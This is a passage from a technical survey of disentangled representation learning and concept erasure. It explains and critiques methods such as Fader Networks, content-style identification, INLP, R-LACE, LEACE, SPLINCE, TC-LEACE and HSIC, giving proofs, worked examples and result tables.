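| Judged real: edited by IcGAN | 11.4% | 22.9% | 9.6% |
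| Edit recognised: Fader Networks | 66.2% | 97.1% | 76.6% |
| Edit recognised: IcGAN | 10.1% | 9.9% | 47.5% |

Fader Networks did much better than IcGAN on both questions, but raters failed to see the intended change in about a third of the mouth edits, possibly because the code still contained the original state of the mouth. Lample and colleagues did not train a new probe on the finished code to check this. Editing also made the images look less realistic. In the smile test, raters judged 75.2% of unedited reconstructions to be real, but only 31.4% of edited ones.

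### The shortcut problem and the reference ambiguity

*Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (Szabó, Hu and colleagues, 2017) studies two ways such a division can fail. In its main example, an image shows a car of type c from viewpoint v. The training data include pairs of images of the same car, but no viewpoint labels. The encoder produces a code for each factor, and the decoder must reconstruct one image from that image's viewpoint code and the other image's car code.

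The first failure is the shortcut problem, in which the viewpoint code describes the entire image, including the car, and the decoder doesn't use the car code. One remedy is to make the viewpoint code too small to describe the car as well, but finding the right size takes trial and error. The other is to train an adversary to distinguish real pairs of images from artificial ones. A real pair shows the same car twice. In an artificial pair, the decoder generates the second image from the first image's car code and a third image's viewpoint code. If the decoder doesn't use the car code, the artificial pair shows two different cars, and the adversary detects the mismatch.

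The remedy worked on computer-generated images of about 3,000 cars. Combined images became worse as the viewpoint code grew from 2 to 128 numbers, but when an adversary was added, the size of the code did not affect their quality.

The second failure, the reference ambiguity, remains even if the car code is perfect. Suppose there are two car types and all viewpoints from −180 to 180 degrees are equally likely. The encoder stores the viewpoint v for the first car type and −v for the second. Both have the same distribution, so the stored number is independent of the car type. The decoder also receives the car type and can reverse the sign when necessary, so reconstruction is perfect.

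The error appears only when one transfers a viewpoint between cars. A picture of the first car at 30 degrees has the code 30, but the decoder renders that code as −30 degrees for the second car, showing it from the wrong side. An adversary cannot detect the error from the code, which shows no dependence, or from the image, which looks realistic. Szabó and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can arise whenever at least two values of the varying factor are equally probable.

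The failure was less common in practice than one might expect from the proof. It did not appear for handwritten digits, animated characters or cars on a white background. With the cars on varied photographic backgrounds, some viewpoints transferred incorrectly, but most transferred correctly. Networks seem more likely to learn a code with a consistent meaning when the data are simple, although neither part of the objective requires this consistency.

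### Recovering the rest when one factor is known

Shaham, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Single Independent Latent Variable*, prove a positive result for autoencoders that receive one factor separately. Let t be the observed factor and s everything else that determines the input x. The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- s and t are independent.
- Together they determine x, and x determines both of them.
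- The encoder and decoder reconstruct x perfectly from the code z and t, including on new data.
- z is exactly independent of t.

The argument compares two ways of counting the information in x. Because x and the pair (s, t) determine each other, and s and t are independent, H(x) = H(s) + H(t). The pair (z, t) also determines x through the decoder, and x determines that pair. Since z and t are independent too,

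H(s) + H(t) = H(x) = H(z) + H(t).

So z has the same entropy as s. If t is known, z also determines s exactly:

I(s; z | t) = H(s).

The proof is for discrete variables, and Shaham and colleagues describe an equivalent version for continuous ones. They summarise the result as recovering s up to an entropy-preserving transformation.

However, this transformation can differ for each value of t, so the theorem does not exclude the reference ambiguity. Let s and t be independent fair bits, and let the code z be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Then z is independent of t, and z and t together determine s, so all the assumptions can hold. But z alone contains no information about s, so recovering s from the code requires knowing t.

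Independence ensures that each value of the code z corresponds to the same value of s for every t if s and z are single continuous numbers, t can vary continuously over an interval, and the encoder is continuous. For each t, z must either always rise or always fall with s, and the direction cannot switch as t changes. Only one rising function and one falling function turn the distribution of s into that of z, so the encoder must use the same function for every t. This argument fails with two or more hidden numbers, because the encoder can rotate them by an angle that depends on t.

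The simplest experiment mixed two independent uniform variables, first linearly and then nonlinearly, and gave the network one of the original variables. The network's code was a smooth function of the other variable, and a standard test found no significant dependence between the code and the known variable.

Shaham and colleagues also used an existing set of camera images of two toy figures, a bulldog and a rabbit, that rotated at different speeds. One camera recorded both figures and the other recorded only the bulldog. With the second camera's image as t, the network could turn the bulldog to a new angle while leaving the rabbit in place. The adversary in this experiment learned to distinguish matching pairs of code and image from mismatched ones.

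For speech, t was the speaker, and the code was supposed to keep everything else. Training used recordings of 30 speakers, who did not have to read the same sentences. Converted speech differed from real recordings of the target speaker by 6.27 on a standard measure of distortion, compared with 7.56 for the best of six other methods. The figures for the other methods came from earlier papers. Shaham and colleagues also added a second adversary that made the output sound more realistic.

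The last application separates the heartbeat of a fetus from that of its mother. Electrodes on the abdomen pick up both, while those on the chest pick up almost only the mother's. The chest signal serves as t. For 60 recordings, Shaham and colleagues measured the strength of the fetal rhythm relative to the maternal one. The ratio was 0.30 in the abdominal signal and 1.84 in the code. The best of four other methods reached 1.32, but the standard deviation across recordings was above 2 for both methods.

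These applications only approximately satisfy the assumptions. Real signals contain noise, chest electrodes measure the mother's heartbeat imperfectly, and no adversary guarantees exact independence. One version trains the adversary to predict a numerical t and penalises the correlation between its prediction and the true value. Even an ideal adversary of this kind detects only changes in the mean of t, so, like plain predictability minimisation, it misses dependence that leaves the mean unchanged.

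### Several domains without matched examples

Sometimes the only label on an image is the collection, or domain, it came from, such as photographs of cats or photographs of dogs. There are no matched examples, such as a cat and a dog in exactly the same pose. Work on such data divides an image's factors into content, which has the same distribution in every domain, and style, whose distribution differs between domains. For animal photographs, content might be the pose and style might be the breed.

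Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, propose a criterion called latent distribution matching. An invertible encoder splits its output into a content block and a style block, under two conditions:

- The content block has the same distribution in every domain.
- Within each domain, the content block is independent of the style block.

The first condition is the goal of domain-adversarial training, and the second is independence between blocks. Under these conditions, the content block is provably an invertible function of the true content, and the style block an invertible function of the true style, though the components within a block may remain mixed. The new theorem requires only two domains, whereas earlier results required every component to be independent and, for a style with ten components, at least 21 domains.

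It assumes that content and style really are independent, that the same smooth, invertible function generates the images in all domains, and that the domains differ enough. The last condition means that, for any set of content and style combinations that depends on style and has positive probability in every domain, the probability must differ between at least two domains.

Shrestha and Fu describe this as a requirement for diverse styles, but as written it is far stricter. Suppose style is a single Gaussian number with variance 1 and a mean of 0 in one domain and 1 in the other. The style has a 34% probability of falling between 0 and 1 in both domains, which violates the condition. By a theorem of Lyapunov, some set of styles violates the condition in this way for any finite number of domains with continuous styles.

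The two conditions on the encoder still permit a reference ambiguity. For example, if content consists of two independent standard Gaussians, the encoder can rotate them by an angle that changes smoothly with style. The rotated content has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of style, and the encoder is still invertible, but the same pose (content) now has a different code for each breed (style). Adding more domains would not prevent this, so experiments are needed to show whether trained networks avoid such solutions.

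Shrestha and Fu also address the choice of block sizes. If the style block is too large, it can hold the whole image while the content block stays constant, which is the shortcut problem again. They therefore look for the solution with the fewest style components, and prove that, under the same assumption about the domains, the guarantee then holds even when the true sizes are unknown.

Their implementation draws content and style from separate random vectors, which makes them independent by construction, and generates an image from the two. One adversary per domain compares these images with real ones. These adversaries are easier to train than ones that compare codes, because the real images do not change during training.

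The method was tested on images of animals in three domains and on two collections of celebrity faces. With the content fixed, images with different styles varied three to five times as much as those from the best earlier method, at similar image quality. Without the penalty on style components, the poses hardly varied, as the shortcut problem would predict. These results show that changing the style block produces varied images. They don't show whether the learned content and style codes match the true ones, because the datasets don't include true codes.

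Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, drop the assumption that content and style are independent. In photographs, for example, the lighting often depends on the objects. They assume instead that a small change in content and a small change in style always move the image in perpendicular directions. If J_c and J_s are the matrices of derivatives of the image with respect to content and style, the condition is

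J_cᵀ J_s = 0.

The condition concerns how the factors affect the image, not how often their values occur together. For example, if content changes only the first of two measurements and style changes only the second, the condition holds no matter how strongly content and style are correlated.

The theorem guarantees that both blocks are recovered up to invertible functions. For content, it relies on Shrestha and Fu's proof and the same strict assumption about the domains. But the new condition excludes the rotation described above, because if the content code turned as style changed, a change in the style code alone would also alter the true content and would no longer be perpendicular to changes in content. When the true directions are only approximately perpendicular, the theorem still guarantees recovery of the content block, but the style block may contain traces of content.

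Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the units of measurement. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but halving the unit of the first measurement turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not.

Calculating all the derivatives for a large image would take too much computation, so Timilsina and colleagues estimate the penalty with random vectors. They first tested the method on handwritten digits whose colours depended on the digit. It could change the digit while keeping the colours, whereas Shrestha and Fu's method and a version without the penalty mixed digit and colour. They then translated photographs between kinds of animals and between male and female faces. In the table, a lower FID means more realistic images, and a higher diversity score means more variation between styles.

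| Method | Animals, FID | Animals, diversity | Faces, FID | Faces, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGANv2 (built for translation) | 15.0 | 0.358 | 14.3 | 0.315 |
| I-StyleGAN (assumes independent components) | 17.6 | 0.370 | 19.7 | 0.200 |
| Shrestha and Fu | 10.5 | 0.411 | 24.6 | 0.283 |
| Timilsina and colleagues | 7.1 | 0.439 | 12.9 | 0.311 |

The new method had the best FID on both datasets. Its advantage over Shrestha and Fu's method on faces is uncertain, because that method's FID was 24.6 in this comparison, but Shrestha and Fu had reported 16.6 on the same collection. The clearest evidence for the perpendicularity condition is that when only that penalty was removed, the model often kept the pose when translating a cat into a dog but failed to keep the intended breed.

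## Linear concept erasure

The adversarially trained encoders in the tweet experiments failed to remove even one labelled attribute, which is a smaller goal than recovering every factor behind the data. One likely reason is that an encoder can change how it stores the attribute faster than the adversary can adapt. Linear concept erasure prevents this with two restrictions. First, the encoder is already trained and stays frozen, and only a linear map applied to its vectors changes. This map is usually a projection, which flattens the space along chosen directions. Second, the adversary must be a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum w · z of the components and adds a constant.

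Restricting the adversary to linear classifiers makes the game much easier to solve. For a fixed projection, the loss of a logistic regression is convex in its weights w, so ordinary training finds the best linear adversary, and no information is missed because the adversary was poorly trained. The goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts the attribute better than a constant guess, though nonlinear classifiers may still do so.

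### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to predict the attribute.
2. Remove the direction w from every vector by replacing z with z − (w · z / w · w) w.

Iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict a concept from the representation vectors, then projects the vectors to remove the direction the classifier uses. That classifier now gives every vector the same score, so the next one, trained on the projected vectors, has to find a different direction. The process stops when a new linear classifier does no better than guessing.

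INLP can remove more than necessary. Suppose a is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each vector has two components, z₁ = a + n₁ and z₂ = n₂. The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier uses z₁ − 0.8z₂, because z₂ helps estimate the noise in z₁, and has 95% accuracy. INLP removes this direction and keeps only the combination 0.8z₁ + z₂, which still predicts a with 68% accuracy. A second round removes that too, leaving nothing. Deleting z₁ alone would be enough, since z₂ is independent of a.

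Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors. They labelled 15,000 words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the line from "she" to "he". A linear classifier initially predicted these labels perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7%. A network with one hidden layer still predicted the labels with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds.

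They also applied INLP to 393,423 online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They projected the vectors from BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained a linear profession classifier on the result. To measure bias, they compared how often the classifier correctly labelled men and women in the same profession. The root-mean-square gap across professions fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. Accuracy dropped more on tweets when dialect and sentiment were strongly correlated. With an 80/20 split, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15 and sentiment accuracy from 84% to 67%.

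In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues proposed removing only the direction between the two class means, which is the direction of z₁ in the example. On the word vectors, one step of this method, called Mean Projection, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer words' nearest neighbours. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

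### R-LACE

INLP picks each direction to suit the current classifier, without asking which projection would hurt the next one most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead put the projection and the classifier in a single minimax game:

min (w) max (P) Σ loss(a, w · Pz).

The classifier minimises its prediction error, and the projection P maximises that error while removing only k dimensions.

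Gradient steps do not work directly on P because a small change to a projection matrix usually produces a matrix that is no longer a projection. Averaging two projections has the same problem. In the plane, the average of a projection onto the horizontal axis and one onto the vertical axis halves every vector and removes nothing. Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure (R-LACE) therefore allows all such averages. For vectors with D components, these are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to D − k, a set known as the Fantope. The algorithm alternates between three steps:

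1. Change w to lower the classifier's loss.
2. Change P to raise that loss.
3. Replace P with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the relaxed game as convex–concave, a type of game that is generally tractable. But that would require the logistic loss to be concave in P, which is chosen to maximise it, and for a fixed classifier the loss is convex in P. The relaxation therefore does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the best projection, and the evidence that it works is experimental.

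For linear regression, they found that the exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the attribute. INLP instead removes the direction of the regression weights. These two directions differ in the same way as z₁ and z₁ − 0.8z₂ in the example.

On the word vectors, R-LACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender prediction to almost 50% by removing one direction, whereas INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. The table shows the results on the biographies. Fine-tuned BERT was trained further to predict professions. The gap measures bias in the same way as before.

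| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| Frozen, R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| Frozen, INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| Frozen, INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned, R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuned with gradient reversal, linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 0.124 |
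| Always guessing the largest class | 53.5% | 30.0% | – |

Gradient reversal failed to remove gender information. Its adversary's accuracy was close to chance during training, but a new classifier predicted gender almost perfectly. R-LACE removed the linear information from fine-tuned BERT, but the gap in the classifier's errors between groups hardly changed, so linear guardedness alone does not equalize them. Nonlinear classifiers also predicted gender from the erased word vectors with more than 90% accuracy.

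### Linear guardedness and zero covariance

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that no iterative search is necessary. They proved that the following three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant, for any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean vector.
- Every component of z has zero covariance with the attribute.

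The proof is short for an attribute a that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the class means. The last two statements are equivalent because

Cov(z, a) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the two classes have equal means, then for any linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, replacing the linear predictor's output for each case with its average output for that case's class cannot raise the average loss. Both classes have the same average output, w · μ plus a constant, so the replacement is a constant predictor.

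For the other direction, suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant. Under cross-entropy, the best constant gives every case the probability p. Changing the weights slightly from w = 0 must not lower the loss, so its gradient there is zero. That gradient is

E[(p − a) z] = −Cov(z, a),

and so the covariance is zero. For an attribute with several classes, the same argument applies to each class in turn.

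Let c = Cov(z, a). Multiplying the vectors by a matrix P changes this covariance to Pc, so by the theorem, P guards the attribute linearly exactly when Pc = 0. Mean Projection always meets this condition, but INLP meets it only once c lies in the span of the directions it has removed, which explains why it can take so many rounds.

### The smallest sufficient change

The condition Pc = 0 determines which direction disappears, but not where the projected points land. Least-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE) uses this freedom to change the vectors as little as possible:

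r(z) = z − W⁻¹ Π W (z − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean, and W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of z. Multiplying by W whitens the data, making its components uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Wc. LEACE whitens the centred vector, finds the part that correlates with the attribute, converts it back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. If z has no variance in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.

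We can see why this change is the smallest by rotating the whitened components so that the first one lies along Wc. Only this component then correlates with the attribute. Each original component is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, and so is its replacement. Since the whitened components are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change equals the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The weight on the first component has to become zero to remove the correlation, but the other weights can stay the same. This argument holds for each original component separately, so the same map is best even if changes to some components matter more than changes to others.

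In the example, c points along z₁. Mean Projection sets z₁ to 0, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE sets z₁ to 0.8z₂, the best linear estimate of z₁ from the remaining component, which gives a mean squared change of 1.36. LEACE is an oblique projection because it moves points horizontally onto a sloping line. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but here the subspace can also be chosen.

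On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE and reduced gender prediction to chance. An existing profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and its gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also the gap to 0.158. To erase part of speech, an attribute with 18 values, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information. LEACE is also fast enough to apply at every layer of a large language model.

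### Equal means, different variances

Two classes can have equal means but different distributions. Suppose a vector has a single component z, and its two equally likely classes are both Gaussian with mean 0, the first with variance 1 and the second with variance 9. The covariance between z and the class is zero, so LEACE changes nothing and a logistic regression gives z zero weight. But values far from zero usually come from the second class. A classifier that chooses the second class whenever |z| exceeds 1.57 is right in 88% of cases from the first class and 60% from the second, or 74% overall.

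Even a linear score can be informative here if the threshold is chosen for accuracy instead of by minimising a convex loss. The rule "second class if z > 1.57" is right 62% of the time. This matters for fairness because decisions usually depend on whether a score passes a threshold. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness gives every group the same average linear score, but selecting everyone above 1.57 would still select 6% of the first class and 30% of the second.

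### Kernelised erasure

Adding z² as a second component would expose the difference in variance, because the mean of z² is 1 in the first class and 9 in the second. A linear classifier on (z, z²) is a nonlinear classifier on z. Kernel methods extend this idea to very large numbers of such features. A kernel is a function that computes the dot product of two feature vectors directly from the original vectors, so the features don't have to be computed.

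Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied R-LACE in such feature spaces, approximating each with 1,024 features. The erased features then have to be converted back into ordinary vectors, but an exact match does not always exist. For instance, if the features of a number z are z and z², erasure might produce (2, 5), which matches no z because the square of 2 is 4. They therefore trained a network to produce vectors whose features were as close as possible to the erased ones.

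Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender from GloVe vectors with over 99% accuracy. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian ones and 75% for Laplace ones. But a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser used.

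Erasing a concept in one feature space equalises the class means of those features only. Suppose a variable z takes the values 1 and −1 equally often in one class, while in the other it is 0 half the time and √2 or −√2 a quarter of the time each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so the features z and z² have equal means and no linear classifier on them beats a constant. Yet the two classes never share a value, and their means differ on the feature z⁴, where they are 1 and 2.

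In theory, Gaussian kernels are an exception, because two distributions with equal means in their infinite feature space must be identical. In practice, the limited number of features and the approximate conversion back to vectors both break this guarantee. Other methods aim for full independence directly.

### Preserving the task with SPLINCE

When the attribute correlates with the task, removing one can damage the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE. If y is the task label, their method, SPLINCE, makes the smallest change that satisfies

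P Cov(z, a) = 0 and P Cov(z, y) = Cov(z, y).

This is impossible if the two covariances point in the same direction, since P would have to remove and preserve it at once.

In the two-component example, suppose y has a covariance of 1 with z₁ and 0.5 with z₂. The three methods then give different outputs:

| Method | Output | Covariance with y | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Projection | (0, z₂) | (0, 0.5) | 2 |
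| LEACE | (0.8z₂, z₂) | (0.4, 0.5) | 1.36 |
| SPLINCE | (2z₂, z₂) | (1, 0.5) | 2.8 |

All three outputs contain the same information, the value of z₂, so a linear classifier retrained on any of them can compute the same scores by adjusting its weights. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, linear models retrained without regularisation make identical predictions, provided that the loss has a unique minimum. Preserving the covariance therefore does not improve the predictions of models retrained under these conditions.

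The choice of erasure method can matter when the retrained classifier is regularised, meaning that training penalises large weights. Producing the score z₂ requires a sum of squared weights of at least 1 after Mean Projection, 0.61 after LEACE and 0.2 after SPLINCE, so the penalty suppresses the task signal least after SPLINCE. Holstege and colleagues tested this by identifying professors from biographies after removing gender information, and toxic comments after removing information about which language they were in. They varied the correlation between the task label and the removed concept in the training data, then tested on data without that correlation. As the correlation grew, SPLINCE became more accurate than LEACE, both overall and on the worst-performing group.

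The choice also matters when the classifier stays frozen, as the last layer of a language model usually does. A frozen classifier with weights (1, 1) would output z₂, 1.8z₂ and 3z₂ for the three methods. Holstege and colleagues erased gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of three Llama models while trying to preserve factual gender, as in "waitress". They measured the factor by which a one-unit increase in each kind of gender score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. A factor of 1 means no effect. All the methods reduced the stereotype factor from 3.6–4.0 to 0.8–0.9. The table shows the factor for factual gender. SAL is a generalisation of Mean Projection.

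| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE each time, but it still changed the models' behaviour, strengthening the effect in both Llama 2 models and weakening it in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues also report that the method sometimes fails in middle layers, where its larger change to the vectors can do damage, and they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

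Another option is to separate the attribute from the task before erasure. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure how much erasing one concept with LEACE harms the prediction of another, then train a transformation of the vectors to reduce this interference. Applying the transformation before existing erasers raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 percentage points at similar levels of leakage.

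### Leakage within each task class

An attribute that is linearly guarded overall can still be predictable within a single task class. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed in 2020 that gender might be guarded across all biographies but predictable among nurses, so they trained each INLP classifier on one randomly chosen profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE and SPLINCE cannot avoid this problem when the task and attribute are binary and correlated and the vectors keep a linear task signal.

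Their main case is a hospital that shares vectors that represent chest X-rays so others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The vectors should not reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which indicates past treatment. In the data, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one.

Suppose a linear score averages 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, regardless of tubes. The average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal. If the score still separates the diagnoses by 1 point in both groups, it must be 0.77 lower for images with a tube:

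| | No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tube | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Tube | −0.77 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The tube is now readable within each diagnosis. The score has also become less useful, because a treated pneumothorax scores only slightly higher than a healthy lung without a tube.

He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the covariance between the vectors and the attribute within each task class. With two classes, this requires removing at most two directions. Fitting the eraser requires task and attribute labels, but it can then be applied to new vectors without them. By design, TC-LEACE leaves the overall correlation that follows from the diagnosis, since anyone who knows the diagnosis can already guess whether there is a tube.

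They tested both erasers on 19,237 X-rays, using vectors from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest images. The table gives the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The "best attacker" is either a linear classifier or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
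| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all images, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused in linear pneumothorax detection, with about the same leakage within each diagnosis. A test on all images together would have missed that leakage. The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a score of 0.886, so the attacker's lower score of 0.804 after LEACE would wrongly suggest that the vectors contain no further information about the tube.

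The linear scores of 0.606 and 0.624 partly reflect errors in estimating the covariances from limited data. When He and colleagues fitted each eraser on the same vectors that the attacker received, the linear scores in the two diagnoses were 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE. With retrained linear classifiers, SPLINCE performed almost the same as LEACE, as the result on identical predictions implies. A different defence, which subtracts the average difference between images with and without tubes, leaked more to a neural network within each diagnosis than the original vectors did.

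The advantage of TC-LEACE depends on a strong correlation. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, its overall benefit was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the most strongly correlated third of pairs, it avoided about two thirds of the task loss that came from comparing images with different values of the attribute. The medical result comes from one pair of labels, and each test set has only 34 images that show a tube but no pneumothorax.

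Neither eraser protects against nonlinear attackers, and even full independence would not remove the conflict. He and colleagues prove that if the vectors are fully independent of the tube, any score that carries information about the diagnosis must also depend on the tube within at least one diagnosis.

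## Nonlinear concept erasure and its cost

A neural network can often still predict an attribute after linear erasure. Nonlinear concept erasure aims for nonlinear guardedness, which means that no classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. This requires the erased vectors to be fully independent of the attribute, and removing all dependence can destroy much of the useful information. Most recent methods for nonlinear erasure do not use a trained adversary.

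### How much information can remain

Let x be the original vector, a the attribute and z the erased vector. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, start from a limit on utility. If I(z; a) = 0, then

I(z; x) ≤ H(x | a).

The eraser receives only x, so once x is known, a adds no information about z, and I(z; x) = I(z; x, a). By the chain rule, this equals I(z; a) + I(z; x | a). Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second is at most H(x | a), the uncertainty about x that remains once a is known.

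Suppose the data consist of eight equally likely words, four male (king, uncle, actor, waiter) and four female (queen, aunt, actress, waitress). Identifying a word takes 3 bits, one of which is its gender. An eraser can pair each male word with a female one and replace both with the pair's number, so that "uncle" and "aunt" both become 2. Each number is equally common in both groups, so it contains no information about gender, and it keeps 2 bits, the most possible once gender is removed. Mutual information is the same for all 24 possible pairings, including those that match unrelated words such as "king" and "waitress".

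Pairing works here because the two groups have the same word frequencies. Suppose instead that one group has two equally common words, while the other has a common word (75%) and a rare one (25%). If the groups are equally likely, H(x | a) is 0.91 bits. But an eraser that always gives a word the same code can make the code frequencies equal in both groups only by giving all four words one code, which removes all information about the word.

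Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues handle unequal groups by assigning codes at random. Their method usually takes one group's frequencies as the target and assigns the other group's words to codes so that words and codes stay as closely linked as possible. With the 50/50 group as the target, the other group's common word gets the first code two thirds of the time and the second code otherwise, and its rare word always gets the second. This keeps 0.66 bits.

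They write that unequal groups cannot reach the limit, which is true if each word has a fixed code or if there are no more codes than words in a group. But with a third code, a random eraser can reach it. For example, the three codes could have frequencies of 50%, 25% and 25% in both groups. In the first group, one word gets code 1 and the other gets code 2 or 3 equally often. In the second, the common word gets code 1 or 2 and the rare word gets code 3. The code and the group together determine the word, so the eraser keeps all 0.91 bits even though the same word can get different codes.

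If some leakage is acceptable, more information can remain. The erasure funnel ε(u) is the smallest possible leakage, in bits, among erasers that keep at least u bits. It satisfies

max(0, u − H(x | a)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(a; x) / H(x).

For the eight words, an eraser that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least 0.5 bits, and the upper bound guarantees that some eraser leaks at most 0.83 bits. One eraser reaches the upper bound by outputting the original word five sixths of the time and a blank otherwise. A better one outputs the word half the time and the pair's number otherwise, and leaks only 0.5 bits.

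On synthetic vectors with equal group distributions, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reached the limit with no measurable leakage. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the attribute. FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods from overlapping teams, leaked less but also kept less information. Both train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each group, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. KRaM also uses a kernel.

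The new method also leaked less than these baselines when it removed gender from GloVe vectors and religion from an OpenAI model's vectors for online comments. It kept about as much information as FaRM and KRaM, measured by how well a network could reconstruct the original vectors. But the theory assumes a finite list of vectors, each with a known probability and belonging to only one group. For real vectors, with up to 3,072 components, the method has to estimate those probabilities from samples.

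### A kernel in place of the adversary

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces the adversary's training with a formula. An adversary could search for a function f of the code z and a function g of the attribute a that maximize the covariance between f(z) and g(a). Adversarial Dependence Minimization trains networks for a similar search. If f and g are instead restricted to functions of norm 1 in the spaces defined by two kernels, linear algebra gives the best pair exactly.

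The largest covariance is the leading singular value of a matrix (or its infinite-dimensional equivalent) that contains the covariances between all features of z and all features of a. The other singular values belong to further pairs of functions. HSIC is the sum of their squares, and one can estimate it from n samples without computing any of the functions:

HSIC ≈ (1/n²) · trace(K H L H).

K contains the kernel similarity between each pair of codes, and L contains the similarity between each pair of attribute labels. Multiplying by H subtracts the averages. With Gaussian kernels, the true HSIC is zero exactly when z and a are independent.

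For two equally common dialects, labelled 1 and −1, L can contain the products of the labels. HSIC is then half the difference between the average similarity of codes from the same dialect and that of codes from different dialects. Suppose a code has two components, each 1 or −1, and the dialect is A when their signs match. No linear classifier can detect this pattern. With the kernel exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two codes, the average similarity is 0.57 within a dialect and 0.37 between dialects, so HSIC is 0.10.

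The result depends heavily on the kernel's width. With exp(−d²/400), all four codes look almost identical, and HSIC falls to 0.000025 although the dependence is unchanged. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between codes.

### Obliviator

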